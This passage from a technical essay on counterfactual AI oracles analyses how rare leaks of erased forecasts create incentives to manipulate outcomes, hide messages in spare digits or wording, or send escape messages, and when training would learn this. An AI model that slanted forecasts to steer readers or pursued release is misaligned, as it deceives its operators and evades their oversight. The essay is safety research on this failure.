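At a leverage of 0.01, the oracle overstates the chance of a sell-out by less than half a percentage point. At 0.1, the error is about eleven times larger, slightly more than proportional because of the 1 − 2α in the denominator. At 1/6 and above, the oracle reports that a sell-out is certain, and the error shrinks as leverage increases because the report can't go above 1 while the actual probability keeps rising. A small error is therefore not by itself evidence of low leverage.

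As the leverage α shrinks, the gain in expected score from the error shrinks faster than the error itself. The gain is α²(p* − ½)²/(1 − 2α), which is roughly proportional to α² when the leak is small. At that scale, a tenfold cut in leverage makes the error about ten times smaller and the gain about a hundred times smaller.

The oracle shifts its report in whichever direction moves the event's probability further from 50%. If the forecast is self-fulfilling and the event is likely, it overstates the chance. Chan also considers forecasts that undermine themselves, such as an announcement that a candidate is almost certain to win, which persuades some of her supporters to stay at home. The slope is then negative. With p* = 0.9 and a slope of −0.1, the best report is about 0.867, and this understatement raises the candidate's actual probability of winning slightly, to about 0.903.

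The same reasoning applies to forecasts of danger. Suppose an accident has a 10% chance and a higher forecast makes it less likely, again with a slope of −0.1. The oracle reports about 13%, and the actual risk falls to about 9.7%. An operator might not mind the exaggeration, since it slightly reduces the risk. If the forecast is instead self-fulfilling, as with a bank run, and the slope is +0.1, the oracle reports 5% when the actual risk is 9.5%.

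### Small errors about small risks

An error that is small in percentage points can still be serious when the event is rare. Suppose a bank has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing this month, and a pessimistic forecast would make failure more likely. Under the Brier score, the oracle reports zero once the leverage reaches 2p*/(1 + 2p*), which is about 0.2% here. If published forecasts always came true, a leak rate of 0.2% would be enough to cause this. The error is only a tenth of a percentage point, but the oracle reports no risk to the operators when there is one.

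The Brier score is part of the problem because it barely distinguishes a forecast of zero from one of 0.001. The logarithmic score distinguishes them better. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and developers of language models use the same quantity, with the sign reversed, as a training loss. A forecaster who reports zero for an event that then happens gets a score of minus infinity, so the oracle never reports zero for a possible event.

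For the bank, the oracle with a logarithmic score reports a risk of about 0.93 in a thousand at a leverage of 0.01. At a leverage of 0.1, it reports about 0.56 in a thousand, while the actual risk is about 0.95 in a thousand. This report is much better than zero, but it still understates the risk by over 40%. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly find that under the logarithmic score, the error remains large near 0 and 1 when measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of an event's chance of happening to its chance of not happening. Log-odds seem the better measure for rare disasters, because an operator preparing for one cares a good deal about whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in two thousand.

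### General bounds on the error

The formula for the Brier score is a special case. Armstrong and O'Rourke build their scores from tangents to a convex curve, and every smooth proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has the same structure. Call the curve G. Its height at p is the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p. The general condition is then

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p) / G″(p)

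where G′ is the steepness of the curve and G″ its curvature. Steepness measures how much an honest forecaster would gain from a slightly different true probability, and so how much the oracle gains by changing the outcome. Curvature measures what a small misreport costs. For the Brier score the ratio of the two is p − ½, which gives the earlier formula. For the logarithmic score it is p(1 − p) times the log-odds, which is never more than about 0.22. The worst error under the logarithmic score is therefore less than half the worst error under the Brier score at the same small leverage.

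Oesterheld and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any number of outcomes. The report p and the actual probabilities f(p) are now lists of numbers, and ‖p − f(p)‖ is the straight-line distance between them. Their Theorem 3 gives

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L_f · L_G / γ

Here L_f is the largest leverage over the range of possible reports, L_G is the maximum steepness of the score's curve, and γ is that curve's minimum curvature.

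The proof works by nudging the oracle's best report toward the actual probabilities. This can't raise the score, because the report was already the best one. If the report is at distance d from the truth, the added accuracy raises the score at a rate of at least γd². The nudge also changes the outcome, which lowers the score at a rate of at most L_f · L_G · d. The loss must be at least as large as the gain, so γd² ≤ L_f · L_G · d, and dividing by γd gives the bound d ≤ L_f · L_G / γ.

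For the Brier score with n outcomes, the right-hand side of the bound is the leverage L_f times √((n − 1)/n). With two outcomes, this limits the error in each probability to half the leverage. At a leverage of 0.1, the limit for the concert is 0.05, and the actual error was 0.045.

Theorem 4 shows that, if L_f is below 1, the distance from the best report to the fixed point, p*, is at most the previous bound divided by 1 − L_f. The bound is larger because a distorted report also changes the actual probabilities, so the report can be further from the fixed point than from those probabilities. The increase is small when leverage is small, about 1% at a leverage of 0.01.

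When the leverage is close to 1, the oracle's report can be almost as far from the fixed point as the range of probabilities allows. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a reaction function whose only fixed point is 0.8 and whose slope below that point is 0.97. If the oracle reports 0, the event has a 2.4% chance. The expected penalty under the Brier score is then 0.024, compared with 0.16 for the honest report of 0.8. So the oracle reports 0, which is nearly accurate, and an event that would have been likely becomes very unlikely. Judging the oracle only by its accuracy would miss most of its influence. Such a large shift can't happen when the leverage is small everywhere, because the report is then close to the fixed point, by Theorem 4.

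These bounds depend on the greatest leverage, not the average. If readers ignored every forecast below 95% but rushed to buy tickets at any forecast above it, the reaction function would jump at 95%, and L_f would have no finite value, even if leaks were rare. The bounds therefore guarantee that small leaks cause small errors only when readers respond gradually.

### Whether a better scoring rule could remove the error

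For yes-or-no questions, the operators can in principle choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like, but such a rule rewards accuracy less evenly. With three or more outcomes, they can't make the error arbitrarily small by choosing a different proper scoring rule. Theorem 7 in the same paper shows that for any such rule and any small enough L_f, some reaction function with leverage L_f leads to an error at least proportional to L_f.

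The third outcome lets the oracle misreport in a direction that barely lowers its score. A report on two outcomes can only go up or down, but the possible reports on three outcomes form a triangle. Honest reports that earn the same expected score lie along curves inside it, like contour lines on a map. The proof uses a nearly straight stretch of one of these curves and constructs a world in which moving the report along it shifts the actual probabilities to ones where an honest forecaster would score more. The oracle gains more from this shift than it loses by misreporting.

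The result is about the worst case and doesn't mean that most leaks cause an error of this size. The proof guarantees only that the worst-case error is at least about 0.013 times the leverage, while the upper bound for the Brier score with three outcomes is about 0.82 times the leverage. A better scoring rule could therefore still reduce the error substantially, but the theorem rules out one whose worst-case error shrinks with, say, the square of the leverage. To reduce the worst-case error tenfold at small leverage, the operators have to cut the leverage roughly tenfold.

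### How large the errors were in simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues also computed the best reports numerically, using the Brier score and straight-line reaction functions. For yes-or-no questions, they varied the slope from 0 to 1 and tried fixed points across the whole range of probabilities. Up to a slope of 0.5, the largest error they found at each slope equalled the theoretical bound. The bound is highest in this range at a slope of 0.5, where a forecast can be wrong by 25 percentage points even though the oracle only chooses which number to report.

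At higher slopes, the largest error falls again. Beyond a slope of ½, the oracle always reports 0 or 1, and the outcome follows the report more closely as the slope increases. At a slope of 1, every report comes true, even though the oracle's influence is at its greatest.

The experiment on questions with five outcomes used 1,000 randomly generated reaction functions. The results cover 948 of them, because 52 runs were abandoned after taking longer than two minutes. The mean error, measured as a straight-line distance, was 0.100, about the same as reporting one outcome as 7 percentage points too likely and another as 7 points too unlikely. Half of the errors were between 0.042 and 0.138. The mean distance from the best report to the fixed point was larger, at 0.152.

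Those figures are a poor guide to small leaks because the outcome in these runs depended heavily on the report. The published averages imply a typical leverage of about 0.56, hundreds of times that of the audited oracle with four leak routes. Extrapolating down to small leaks doesn't work either. The straight line that best fits the errors is −0.031 + 0.234 times the leverage, which gives a negative error below a leverage of about 0.13, and the error is a distance, so it can't be negative. The theorems are a better guide in that range because they imply that the error shrinks toward zero as the leverage does.

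In the simulations, leverage alone was a poor guide to the size of the error, with a correlation of only 0.31. The error correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.41, with how far the fixed point was from giving all five outcomes equal chances. This fits the yes-or-no formula, in which the error is the leverage times the distance of the report from 50%. At the same leak rate, a leak tends to distort the report more when the answer is nearly certain than when it is a toss-up.

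### The same bound in machine learning

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) proved a similar bound for machine-learning models in general. In one of its examples, a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default and charges higher interest to those it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. The model's settings therefore affect the data the bank later uses to judge it.

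They measure this effect by a sensitivity, which limits how far the distribution of the data can move per unit change in the model's settings. They write it as ε, but it corresponds to leverage and not to the leak rate, so call it s. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it brings about, which for forecasts under a proper scoring rule means a fixed point. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss once the effect on the data is included. Their Theorem 4.3 puts the distance between the two at no more than

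2 · L_z · s / γ

where L_z is how fast the loss can change with the data and γ is again the least curvature. Here too, the distance is at most proportional to the influence.

A simple example is a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. The stable prediction exceeds 0.5 by μ/(1 − s) and the optimal one by μ/(1 − 2s), where μ is the coin's bias before any influence and s is the strength of the prediction's influence. With μ = 0.36 and s = 0.1, the stable prediction is 0.9 and the optimal one is 0.95, the same as for the concert at a leverage of 0.1.

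The work of Perdomo and colleagues has no counterpart to Oesterheld and colleagues' bound on the error ‖p − f(p)‖, because a model's settings, unlike a probability, can't match or fail to match the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues also treat the performative optimum as desirable, since the bank wants to make as few costly mistakes as it can. But for the operators of an oracle, the same optimum is the manipulative answer, and the gap between it and the fixed point measures the manipulation.

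The bound is tight only when the sensitivity is small relative to the curvature of the loss. A careful operator with a small leak is in that situation, but a bank whose interest rates help cause defaults may not be. The bound is therefore consistent with a later paper, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021), which stresses that stable models can be far from optimal.

### A leak in the company example

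Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed perfect erasure in their company experiment. The following figures are newly calculated, not taken from their paper, and show how the best answer changes if hidden predictions sometimes leak.

As before, a company with baseline profit B earns B if the prediction o stays hidden and 0.7B + 0.6o if people read it, which now happens in a share ε of scored episodes. Average profit across these episodes is therefore

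μ(o) = B(1 − 0.3ε) + 0.6εo

The leverage is 0.6ε per unit of predicted profit. Setting o = μ(o) gives the fixed point:

o = B(1 − 0.3ε) / (1 − 0.6ε)

The answer that minimises squared error is different. The expected squared error is (1 − ε)(o − B)² + ε(0.4o − 0.7B)², where the first part comes from the hidden predictions and the second from the leaked ones. It is lowest at

o = B(1 − 0.72ε) / (1 − 0.84ε)

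The operators could also use the rule 2Fo − o², where F is the actual profit. Its expected value is 2oμ(o) − o², which is highest at

o = B(1 − 0.3ε) / (1 − 1.2ε)

as long as ε is below 5/6. For a company with a baseline of 6, the answers are:

| Leak rate ε | Fixed point | Best answer under squared error | Best answer under 2Fo − o² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.018 | 6.007 | 6.055 |
| 0.1 | 6.191 | 6.079 | 6.614 |
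| 0.5 | 7.286 | 6.621 | 12.75 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | No finite maximum |

Without a leak, all three answers are 6. Armstrong and O'Rourke could treat the two scores as interchangeable because the scores differ by F², which the oracle could not influence. At a 10% leak rate the oracle can influence F², so one score leads it to predict too low a number and the other too high.

To see why, write v for the variance of profit across scored episodes. The two expected scores are

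squared error: −(μ − o)² − v

2Fo − o²: −(μ − o)² + μ²

Both penalise a prediction that differs from average profit, but the squared-error score also penalises variance. Leaks add variance because the company earns more when the prediction leaks. With a prediction of 6, it earns 7.8 if the prediction leaks and 6 if it doesn't. A lower prediction narrows this gap, so the oracle predicts less than the average profit. At a leak rate of 10%, it predicts 6.08, while profit averages 6.18.

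The other score doesn't penalize variance. It rewards a high μ², which for a profitable company means a high profit. The oracle therefore predicts more than the average profit, because higher predictions raise profits. The gap equals the leverage times the prediction. At a leak rate of 10%, the oracle predicts 6.61 while profit averages 6.22.

At a leak rate of 100%, the squared-error answer again equals the fixed point. Every prediction is then public, so the oracle has no difference between leaked and hidden episodes to reduce, and in this simple model 10.5 is exactly right. Under 2Fo − o², the best prediction grows without limit as the leak rate approaches 5/6, where the leverage is ½. The best report for the concert reached an extreme well before that leverage but, as a probability, couldn't go above 1, whereas the formula puts no cap on a profit forecast. Real investors would stop believing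 the forecast at some point, so the formula describes high leak rates poorly, but it is reasonable near zero.

The two scores can also push the probability of a yes-or-no event in opposite directions. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* includes a proof that a rule built on the curve G(p) = p², as 2Fo − o² is, always rewards making the event more likely. For example, if the self-fulfilling forecast of a company's failure is 10% and the leverage is 0.1, the oracle reports 5% under the Brier score, and the chance of failure falls to 9.5%. Under the other rule it reports 11.25%, and the chance rises to 10.125%. With perfect erasure, an operator would see no difference between the two rules.

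When there is a leak, the choice of zero point also affects the prediction. Suppose the operators subtract 10 from every profit and every prediction before applying 2Fo − o², perhaps because 10 was last year's target. Without a leak, the oracle still predicts 6. With a 10% leak, the score now rewards profits far from 10, which for this company is easier to achieve by lowering profit. The best prediction falls from 6.61 to 5.93, while profit averages 6.18.

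All these distortions are small when the leak is small. At the audited oracle's total leverage of 0.00096, using the rule 2Fo − o² without the subtraction would overstate a profit of about 6 by less than 0.006.

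## When a small leak changes the answer all at once

A small leak causes only small errors in a reported number because the oracle can move the number a little at a time and readers' responses change gradually with it. An oracle that chooses among distinct answers, such as written reports, may have no intermediate option between the honest answer and a manipulative one. It gives whichever scores higher, so a slight rise in the leak rate can switch it from the honest answer to the manipulative one.

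### The switching point

Suppose the operators ask for a written forecast of the concert's ticket sales, and a fixed rule grades its accuracy from 0 to 1. An honest forecast scores 0.70 whether or not it leaks. An exaggerated forecast that calls the concert almost sold out scores 0.65 if nobody reads it. If it leaks, people hurry to buy tickets, sales come close to the prediction, and it scores 0.90.

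If an answer scores a when nobody reads it and b when people do, its expected score at leak rate ε is

(1 − ε)a + εb

Write c for what the manipulative answer loses in accuracy when nobody reads it, and d for what it gains over the honest answer when people do. Its expected advantage over the honest answer is then εd − (1 − ε)c, which is positive once ε passes

ε* = c / (c + d)

For the exaggerated report, c is 0.05 and d is 0.2, so the switching point ε* is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. At a leak rate of 10%, the exaggerated report earns 0.675 on average, less than the honest report's 0.70. At 30%, it earns 0.725. Below 20%, the best answer is already completely honest, so cutting the leak rate from 19% to 1% doesn't make it more honest.

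The switching point is low when exaggerating lowers the unread score only slightly. Suppose a subtler exaggeration scores 0.699 when unread and still scores 0.90 when it leaks. Then c is 0.001, and ε* is 0.001/0.201, or about 0.5%. The audited oracle with four leak routes had a total leak rate of 0.30%, which is slightly below this switching point, so the honest answer would still score higher on average.

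These examples assume that the honest answer scores the same whether or not people read it, only to keep the arithmetic simple. The formula depends on the difference between the two answers' scores when nobody reads them and the difference when people do. If publication also lowers the honest answer's score, d is larger and the switching point is lower. Since some leaks matter more than others, d should be the average gain across all the leaks.

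The incentive comes only from leaked episodes, but the harm extends to episodes without erasure. The oracle has to answer before it knows whether erasure will occur, so an answer that scores best because of rare leaks is also the one people read when there is no erasure. With a 1% erasure rate and a 0.5% leak rate, 20,000 episodes contain 200 scored ones, one of which leaks. That single leak is just enough to make the subtle exaggeration the best answer, and people then read it in the 19,800 episodes without erasure.

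Just above the switching point, changing answers earns very little extra reward. The advantage is (c + d)(ε − ε*), so at a leak rate of 21% the first exaggeration scores only 0.0025 points more than the honest answer. Although the best answer has changed completely, training might need a great many episodes to learn it.

A bare probability can also jump if readers respond abruptly. Suppose the concert has a 90% chance of selling out, readers ignore any forecast below 95%, and a leaked forecast of 95% or more makes a sell-out certain. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.95 instead of 0.9 lowers the expected score by 0.0025 if nobody reads the forecast. If the forecast leaks, reporting 0.95 scores −0.0025, while the honest report has an expected score of −0.09, so the gain is 0.0875. The oracle therefore reports exactly 90% until the chance of a leak passes 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0875), or about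 2.8%, and then jumps straight to 95%.

### When the manipulative answer costs nothing

If c is zero, the formula gives ε* = 0. The manipulative answer is then as accurate as the honest one when nobody reads it, so the two score equally under perfect erasure. Any positive leak rate, even one in a billion, gives the manipulative answer a higher expected score.

An exercise in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) has the same structure. Someone chooses y between 0 and 1 to minimize −xy, where x is outside their control. The best choice is y = 1 if x is positive, however small, and y = 0 if x is negative. If x is zero, every y is equally good. If x is the leak rate and y measures how manipulative the answer is, every answer minimizes −xy under perfect erasure, but only the most manipulative answer available does so once there is any leak.

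An oracle may behave differently with no leak than with a very small one. With no leak, the score doesn't determine which answer the oracle gives, so the answer depends on other things, such as how training began or which phrasing is more common in the training text. If an operator tests an oracle under perfect erasure and sees only honest answers, those answers may be only a habit from training.

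Salas describes two conventions for such ties in problems where a leader moves first and a follower responds. The optimistic convention assumes that an indifferent follower does what suits the leader, while the pessimistic one assumes it does what harms the leader most. The operators are the leader here, because they set the leak rate and the oracle responds. At zero leak, a counterfactual oracle's honest and manipulative answers tie, so calling it safe relies on the optimistic convention. An operator who uses the pessimistic convention already has to treat the manipulative answer as possible at zero leak. The first small leak then doesn't make the worst case any worse, though it may make it much more likely.

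A near-tie has almost the same effect as an exact tie. If c is one billionth and d is 0.2, the oracle strictly prefers honesty under perfect erasure, but it loses that preference once the leak rate reaches one in 200 million. No operator could confirm a rate that low by watching for leaks.

### Why the score changes smoothly when the answer doesn't

Each answer's expected score, plotted against the leak rate ε, is a straight line from a at ε = 0 to b at ε = 1. The best attainable score is the upper edge of all these lines. It bends where one line overtakes another, but it never jumps. Because it is the maximum of straight lines, it is convex, so its slope never decreases as ε grows.

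The honest report on the concert scores 0.70 whether or not anyone reads it. A slanted report, which plays down the reasons people might stay away, scores 0.699 if unread and 0.72 if read. The exaggerated report scores 0.65 if unread and 0.90 if read, as before.

| Leak rate | Honest | Slanted | Exaggerated | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7000 | 0.6990 | 0.6500 | Honest |
| 4% | 0.7000 | 0.6998 | 0.6600 | Honest |
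| 10% | 0.7000 | 0.7011 | 0.6750 | Slanted |
| 25% | 0.7000 | 0.7043 | 0.7125 | Exaggerated |

The oracle switches to the slanted report at a leak rate of about 4.8% and to the exaggerated one at about 21.4%. At each switch the old and new answers have the same expected score, so an operator who watches only the average score gets no warning. Because of convexity, as the leak rate rises, each new answer scores worse than the last when nobody reads it and better when people do, and the oracle never returns to an answer it has dropped.

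The general result behind this is the maximum theorem, which Claude Berge proved in 1959. *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Voorneveld, 2013) gives the classic statement. The theorem applies to the oracle if the expected score varies continuously with the leak rate and the answer, and the set of available answers is compact. Any finite list of texts is compact, and so is the range of probabilities from 0 to 1. Under these conditions, the best attainable score is continuous in the leak rate, and the set of best answers is upper semicontinuous.

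Upper semicontinuity guarantees that at leak rates close enough to a given value, every best answer is close to one that is best at that value. An answer that is best at every tiny positive leak rate must therefore be at least tied for best at zero. But the honest answer can be among the best at zero even if no answer close to it is best at any positive rate. So the best answer can change abruptly even though the best achievable score changes continuously with the leak rate.

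The theorem requires the set of possible answers to be compact. The set of texts of any length isn't compact, and Armstrong and O'Rourke put no limit on how much a counterfactual oracle may write. Feinberg and colleagues extend the theorem to sets that aren't compact, provided, roughly, that the set of answers scoring above any given level is compact. That condition would also fail if there were infinitely many equally accurate texts.

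Capping the score is enough to keep the best attainable score continuous in the leak rate. If being read never changes an answer's score by more than one point, then raising the leak rate by one percentage point can't change the best attainable score by more than 0.01. Without a cap, the best attainable score can jump. Suppose that for every whole number n there is an answer that scores n points below the honest answer when unread and gains n² points when it leaks. With perfect erasure, the honest answer is best, but at any positive leak rate, a large enough n makes the expected score arbitrarily high.

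### How much slack a written answer leaves

Whether c is zero in practice depends on which parts of the answer the machine scores. If the operators want a probability with an explanation, and the machine scores only the probability, then every explanation attached to the honest probability gets the same score. The oracle can therefore choose the explanation that would influence readers most without lowering its score.

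Even when a machine grades the whole text, many different reports can get the same score. If a report has 50 places where either of two phrasings is equally accurate, there are 2⁵⁰ versions, or about a quadrillion, that all score the same when nobody reads them. Swapping one true detail for another adds more.

Numerical answers also have slack if the oracle can write enough digits. Under the Brier score, changing the digits after the fourth decimal place of a probability worsens the expected score by less than 0.00000001 points. If those digits carried a message that gained the oracle 0.2 points when somebody read it, the switching point would be below one in 20 million. Rounding the number before anyone can see it would remove this slack.

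When a question has a short list of possible answers, two of them seldom tie exactly, though they can come close. If the operators ask which outcome is most likely, Armstrong and O'Rourke's score rises with the probability of the outcome the oracle names. Suppose they ask which of several companies will grow fastest, and the two leading candidates, North and South, each have a 40% chance if nobody reads the answer. Being named in public would raise North's chance to 50% and South's to 45%. With perfect erasure the two answers score equally, but with any leak the oracle names North. If North's chance were 39.9% instead, and being named still added ten points, the oracle would name South until the leak rate reached 2%. Above that rate it would name North, because each percentage point of leak adds 0.1 points to North's average chance and only 0.05 to South's.

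So it seems safe to assume that long answers nearly always leave the oracle a choice where c is zero or close to it. The value of d is uncertain. The oracle may choose between "many" and "a lot of" 50 times, however cleverly, without ever changing what a reader does, but its choice of which risks to mention in an investment report could change a great deal. People debating oracles have made arguments about this, but apparently no one has measured it.

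One participant in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* argued that nothing in the design rules out a message that would persuade its readers to release the oracle, but nothing pushes the oracle toward one either. The chance of producing such a message at random would be infinitesimal, unless such messages are common among the answers that score well. This seems right if erasure is perfect. If exactly one of the quadrillion versions of a report were dangerous, an oracle choosing among them at random would almost never produce it. But if that version is also the one whose score would rise most from being read, a perfect score-maximiser will pick it every time at any positive leak rate.

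### What an escape message could gain

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that one output frees the oracle and earns the largest possible reward. In a leaked episode, that output therefore gets the maximum score. This makes d the maximum score minus the honest answer's expected score, a difference whose size depends on the scale.

The maximum Brier score is 0. If an event has a 70% chance, an honest report has an expected score of −0.21, so even a perfect escape gains only 0.21, assuming the Brier score still determines the oracle's reward after its release. Sending the escape message may also lower the score a lot. If the message replaces the forecast and the machine gives unreadable answers the minimum score of −1, then c, the score lost by sending it, is 0.79. The switching point is then a leak rate of 79%, far above what a careful operator would tolerate.

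Small changes to the set-up bring it down quickly:

| Escape message | Cost c | Gain d | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a single forecast | 0.79 | 0.21 | 79% |
| Replaces one of 100 forecasts in the same episode | 0.79 | 21 | 3.6% |
| Replaces a single forecast, and release is worth 1,000 points | 0.79 | 1,000 | 0.08% |
| Sits beside an honest forecast at no cost | 0 | Any gain | 0 |

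In the second row, the operators put 100 questions into one episode and add up the scores. If nobody reads the message, it spoils only one forecast. If it leaks and the freed oracle makes all 100 events turn out as forecast with certainty, the oracle gains 0.21 on each. In the third row, release lets the oracle set its own reward, and a larger reward would lower the switching point in proportion. If that reward has no limit and the oracle loses only a finite amount of score by sending the message, no positive leak rate is low enough to prevent the switch.

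The table is useful even to an operator who doesn't accept Armstrong and O'Rourke's assumption. A cap on the reward keeps d small if it still holds after an escape, but it offers no protection when the oracle loses no reward by sending the message. The switching point is then zero for any positive d, and the size of d affects only the strength of the incentive.

### Several self-fulfilling answers

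A test at small leak rates can also miss a change that involves no hidden message. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If everyone reads a forecast of p, the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove correct once published. The 60% forecast is unstable. Publishing a forecast of 65% makes the probability of a run about 66%, so an oracle that kept correcting its forecast would move away from 60% and toward 90%.

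Now suppose the forecast leaks in a share ε of scored episodes, and that the chance of a run when nobody reads it is q. Across scored episodes the chance is

(1 − ε)q + εf(p)

The slope of this expression is ε times the slope of f, which peaks at 1.245 near a forecast of 53%. If ε is below 1/1.245, or about 0.80, the expression's slope is below 1 everywhere, so exactly one answer is self-fulfilling. There can be more than one only at higher leak rates.

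The leak rate at which new fixed points appear depends on the unread chance, q. When q is 60%, they appear at a leak rate of about 80.6%, and when q is 90%, at about 91.4%. When q is 10%, which seems the most natural case for a sound bank, 10% remains the only fixed point until the leak rate reaches about 96.7%. A new one then appears near 75% and immediately splits in two. By full publication, the two have moved to 60% and 90%.

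An operator who tested this oracle at leak rates of 1%, 10% and 50% would find only one self-consistent forecast at each rate. The operator could not tell from these fixed points alone that a published forecast of 90% could also come true.

The score-maximising answer also jumps, at almost the same leak rate. Suppose the chance of a run is 10% when the forecast is unread. Under the Brier score, the best report falls gradually from 10% to about 3% as the leak rate rises from zero to 97%, because a lower forecast makes a run less likely. At a leak rate of about 97.1%, the best report jumps to 100%. The chance of a run in scored episodes rises from about 8% to about 92%, but the expected score hardly changes, as Berge's theorem requires.

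A scoring rule that keeps reports close to fixed points would still not make the oracle indifferent among them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring fixed point is always the one with the lowest or highest probability, because the expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of the probability. The Brier score gives 10% and 90% the same expected score, −0.09, and 60% a worse one, −0.24. The rule built on the curve p² gives 90% the highest expected score, so it would favour the run. Heitzig suggests that the oracle report a set of values instead of a single probability.

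The 80% figure is specific to this bank and its fairly calm depositors. In general, additional fixed points can't appear until the leak rate reaches one divided by the steepest slope of the reaction function. If depositors ignored most forecasts but panicked within a narrow range of them, so that the slope there reached 50, a second self-fulfilling answer could appear at a leak rate of just over 2%.

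## Whether training picks up a small incentive

Training adjusts the network in small steps according to a rule, rather than comparing all possible answers to find the one that scores highest. Some rules leave out the answer's effect on the outcome. An oracle trained by such a rule can settle on honest answers even though manipulative ones would score higher.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, introduced terms for the difference between an incentive existing and a learner acting on it. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the learner's performance. It is hidden if the learner acts as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would take up the behaviour more often than chance. An incentive to manipulate is present whenever a leak has leverage, but whether it is revealed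 depends on the training method.

### Supervised updates treat the outcome as fixed

In supervised learning, the update depends on how a slightly different answer would have scored against the recorded outcome. Under the Brier score, −(p − y)², the slope with respect to the report p is 2(y − p), so each update moves the report toward the recorded outcome y. Averaged over many episodes, this slope is 2(f(p) − p). The full slope of the expected score also includes f′(p)(2p − 1), the reward for influence. The supervised update omits this term because it treats y as a fixed 0 or 1, even if a different report would have led to a different y.

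On average, supervised training therefore settles at the fixed point, which for the concert is 0.9 whatever the leverage. At a leverage of 0.1, the score-maximising report is 0.95. If the oracle started there, the average supervised slope would be −0.09, which would push the report down toward 0.9.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point performatively stable. Oesterheld and colleagues use a game to explain how it differs from the score-maximising answer. The first player picks a report, and the second picks a number to match the probability that the report causes. The first player's score depends on how well the report matches the second player's number. If both choose at once, they can settle only at a fixed point. If the first player chooses first, knowing that the second will respond, the best choice is the score-maximising answer.

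In the company example with a 10% leak, the best prediction was 6.08 under squared error and 6.61 under the rule 2Fo − o². But once F is a recorded number, both scores have the same slope, 2(F − o), so supervised training leads to the fixed point, 6.19, under either rule. Subtracting last year's target from every figure also no longer changes the prediction.

Training can fail to converge if leverage is high. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if leverage is below 1 everywhere, repeatedly replacing the report with the probability it caused leads to the fixed point from any starting report. For gradient steps, they prove local convergence, which for the Brier score also requires leverage below 1 at the fixed point. A leak of a few percent keeps leverage well below 1 unless readers respond very abruptly. Where several fixed points exist, as in the bank-run example, the starting point determines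 which one training reaches, and the score does not affect the choice.

This protection requires a label to compare with the network's output, so it suits an oracle that outputs a number directly. A written report has no single correct wording, and a judge's grade doesn't show how each word should change, so operators who want to raise the grade usually use reinforcement learning. Developers also use reinforcement learning for language models that reason before giving a probability, as Turtel, Franklin and colleagues did with Polymarket questions. Unfortunately, long written answers are also the most likely to leave room for manipulation without making the answer less accurate.

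### Reinforcement learning credits an answer with its effects

Policy-gradient methods, the most common kind of reinforcement learning for language models, sample an answer, observe its score, and make the answer more likely if it beat a baseline and less likely if it fell short. The update doesn't depend on why an answer scored well, so it strengthens an answer that scored well because somebody read it and acted on it just as it would a good forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that these updates follow the full slope, including the term for influence, and so move towards the score-maximising answer. The same is true of Q-learning, which estimates the average score of each answer, if the oracle tries out answers at random.

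Suppose an oracle writes its reports in either a plain or a slanted style. The two styles are equally accurate when nobody reads the reports, but a slanted report gains 0.2 points when it leaks. At a leak rate of ε, the slanted style earns 0.2ε points more on average. Training's average push toward the slanted style is proportional to this advantage, so a leak rate ten times lower makes the push ten times weaker.

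The noise doesn't shrink with the leak. Some questions are hard and some forecasts are unlucky, and each good or bad score strengthens or weakens whichever style the oracle happened to use. Over n scored episodes, the push adds up in proportion to n, while the noise grows only as √n because its ups and downs partly cancel. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the oracle starts out using each style half the time, the push equals one standard deviation of the accumulated noise after about 4/ε² scored episodes:

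| Leak rate | Average advantage of the slanted style | Scored episodes until push equals noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 400 |
| 1% | 0.002 | 40,000 |
| 0.30% | 0.0006 | 440,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0002 | 4 million |

The third row is the leak rate of the audited oracle with four routes. At *FutureWorld*'s target of 500 questions a day, 440,000 scored episodes would take almost two and a half years. With far fewer episodes, the oracle is nearly as likely to drift toward the plain style as toward the slanted one. The operators are protected because training ends. More training with smaller steps averages out the noise, so in principle the oracle can learn from a leak of any size.

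The calculation assumes that slanted and plain reports score exactly the same when nobody reads them. If slanting lowered the score by 0.05 points in unread episodes, as it did for the exaggerated concert report, then at a 1% leak the slanted style would average 0.0475 points less than the plain one. This difference in favor of honesty would equal the noise after only about 70 scored episodes. So training with a small leak can reinforce only manipulations that barely lower the score in unread episodes, and it reinforces them slowly.

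Nudging a reported number is even harder to learn. At a leverage of 0.01, reporting 0.904 for the concert instead of 0.9 gains 0.000016 points, while the Brier score of a single 90% forecast has a standard deviation of 0.24. Telling the two reports apart by their average scores would take hundreds of millions of scored episodes.

Policy-gradient training also can't strengthen a manipulative answer until the oracle has produced one. If the oracle rarely slants its reports at first, training can reinforce slanting only through the few episodes in which a report is both slanted and leaked. The expected time before slanted reports become dominant is then roughly proportional to 1/(π₀ · ε), where π₀ is the initial share of slanted reports and ε is the probability that a report leaks. Making slanted reports ten times rarer at the start causes about as much delay as making leaks ten times rarer.

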